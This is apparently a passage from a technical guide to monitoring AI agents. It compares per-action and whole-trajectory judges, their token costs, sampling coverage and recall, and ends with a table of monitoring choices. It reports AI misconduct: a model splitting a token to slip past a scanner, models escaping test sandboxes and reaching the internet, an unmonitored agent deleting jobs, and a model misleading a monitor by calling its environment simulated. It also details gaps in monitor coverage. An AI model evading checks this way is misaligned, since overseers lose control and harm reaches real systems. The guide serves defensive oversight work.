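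A second level of judging can cover some of those gaps with a moderate number of extra tokens. If 7.2% of the actions in the 49-step run need review and the judge reads the full history each time, these checks use about 51,000 tokens, including headers, and can prevent harm outside the sandbox. A whole-trajectory call after the run adds 26,500 tokens and can find harm inside the sandbox. The total is about 78,000 tokens before any caching discount, roughly a ninth of what judging every step with its full history would use.

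### Watching the run as a whole

An audit after the run comes too late to stop an agent that gets around the checks on single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that did this. A scanner blocked one of the model's actions because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text.

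OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to stop if it hadn't timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI published no error rates for the monitor.

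Anthropic added a narrower live check after its models reached real systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

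### Scanning finished runs

Anthropic relies mainly on post-hoc scanning to monitor ordinary internal use of its agents. In April 2026, it described two monitors. The first reads only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning, and covers all such output from the most common agent programs. The second also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier part of the run. It covers a 25% sample of outputs with consequential tool calls from those programs, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor flags.

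A monitor that samples a quarter of the calls can read more than a quarter of the actions, because each prompt repeats the history. If the system samples calls independently, an action followed by nine more eligible calls has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one sampled prompt, but the last action in a run has only a 25% chance. For the 49-step run, the monitor reads about 153,000 log tokens on average, a quarter of what judging every step would take. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor has only about a 9% chance of reading any part of a 49-call run.

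The output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic. Other software removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. On synthetic examples of harmful reasoning, this monitor caught 72%. It sometimes missed cases where the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

Anthropic also tested the monitor on longer contexts by adding harmless work before a set of internal and synthetic cases. A version that reasoned before answering caught 87% of the cases with either 200,000 or 400,000 extra tokens. A version that answered immediately caught 81% with 200,000 extra tokens and 77% with 400,000. Anthropic does not report matching false-alarm rates for either version.

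High recall does not help with runs that are never monitored. The sampling rates were the same in Anthropic's next risk report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the security incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another incident, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

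A search for one known kind of harm can cover far more logs. After the incidents in its security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the search selected. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But Claude could review only what the search selected, and an earlier search for the same problem had missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access.

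More context can also mislead a judge. Anthropic found that new post-hoc monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have missed one of its three main incidents, in which a model published a malicious software package. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, which misled the monitor. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three. A second judge that reads only the actions could therefore be more useful than one that sees the same evidence as the first.

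Monitoring can take up a noticeable share of a developer's computing budget. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring at OpenAI takes about 20% extra computing power during development.

### Choosing a level for each purpose

The table gives a starting point for each purpose. An operator with several purposes can combine rows, for example by checking risky actions before they execute and auditing every finished run.

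| Purpose | Level | Context to supply | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an irreversible action | Each risky action, before it runs | Operator's rules, user's messages, earlier calls, and any results the rules depend on | Vague consent taken as approval; false alarms that add up over a run |
| Stop an agent that works around restrictions | The trajectory so far, at intervals during the run | Every restriction and all earlier actions, including blocked ones | A flag that comes after the harm |
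| Confirm that the agent made a required check | Whole trajectory, or a ledger updated at each step | The rule and every step up to the action that needed the check | A missing check assumed to be somewhere in a long log |
| Audit a finished run of moderate length | Whole trajectory | Rules, request, calls and observations | Harm missed in the middle of the log |
| Audit a run too long for one reliable call | Overlapping chunks, with a summary or ledger carried forward | Opening instructions and all user messages with every chunk | Evidence split between chunks; false alarms that add up |
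| Scan a very large number of runs | A cheap first pass, then the whole trajectory | Little at first, then the full record | Unsafe runs that the first pass never selects |
| Find where a run went wrong | Whole trajectory, with numbered steps | Rules and all observations, including later ones | The step where damage appeared named instead of its cause |
| Compare agents | Whole trajectory, with people checking a random sample of each agent's runs | The same kinds of material for every agent | Error rates that differ between agents or with run length |
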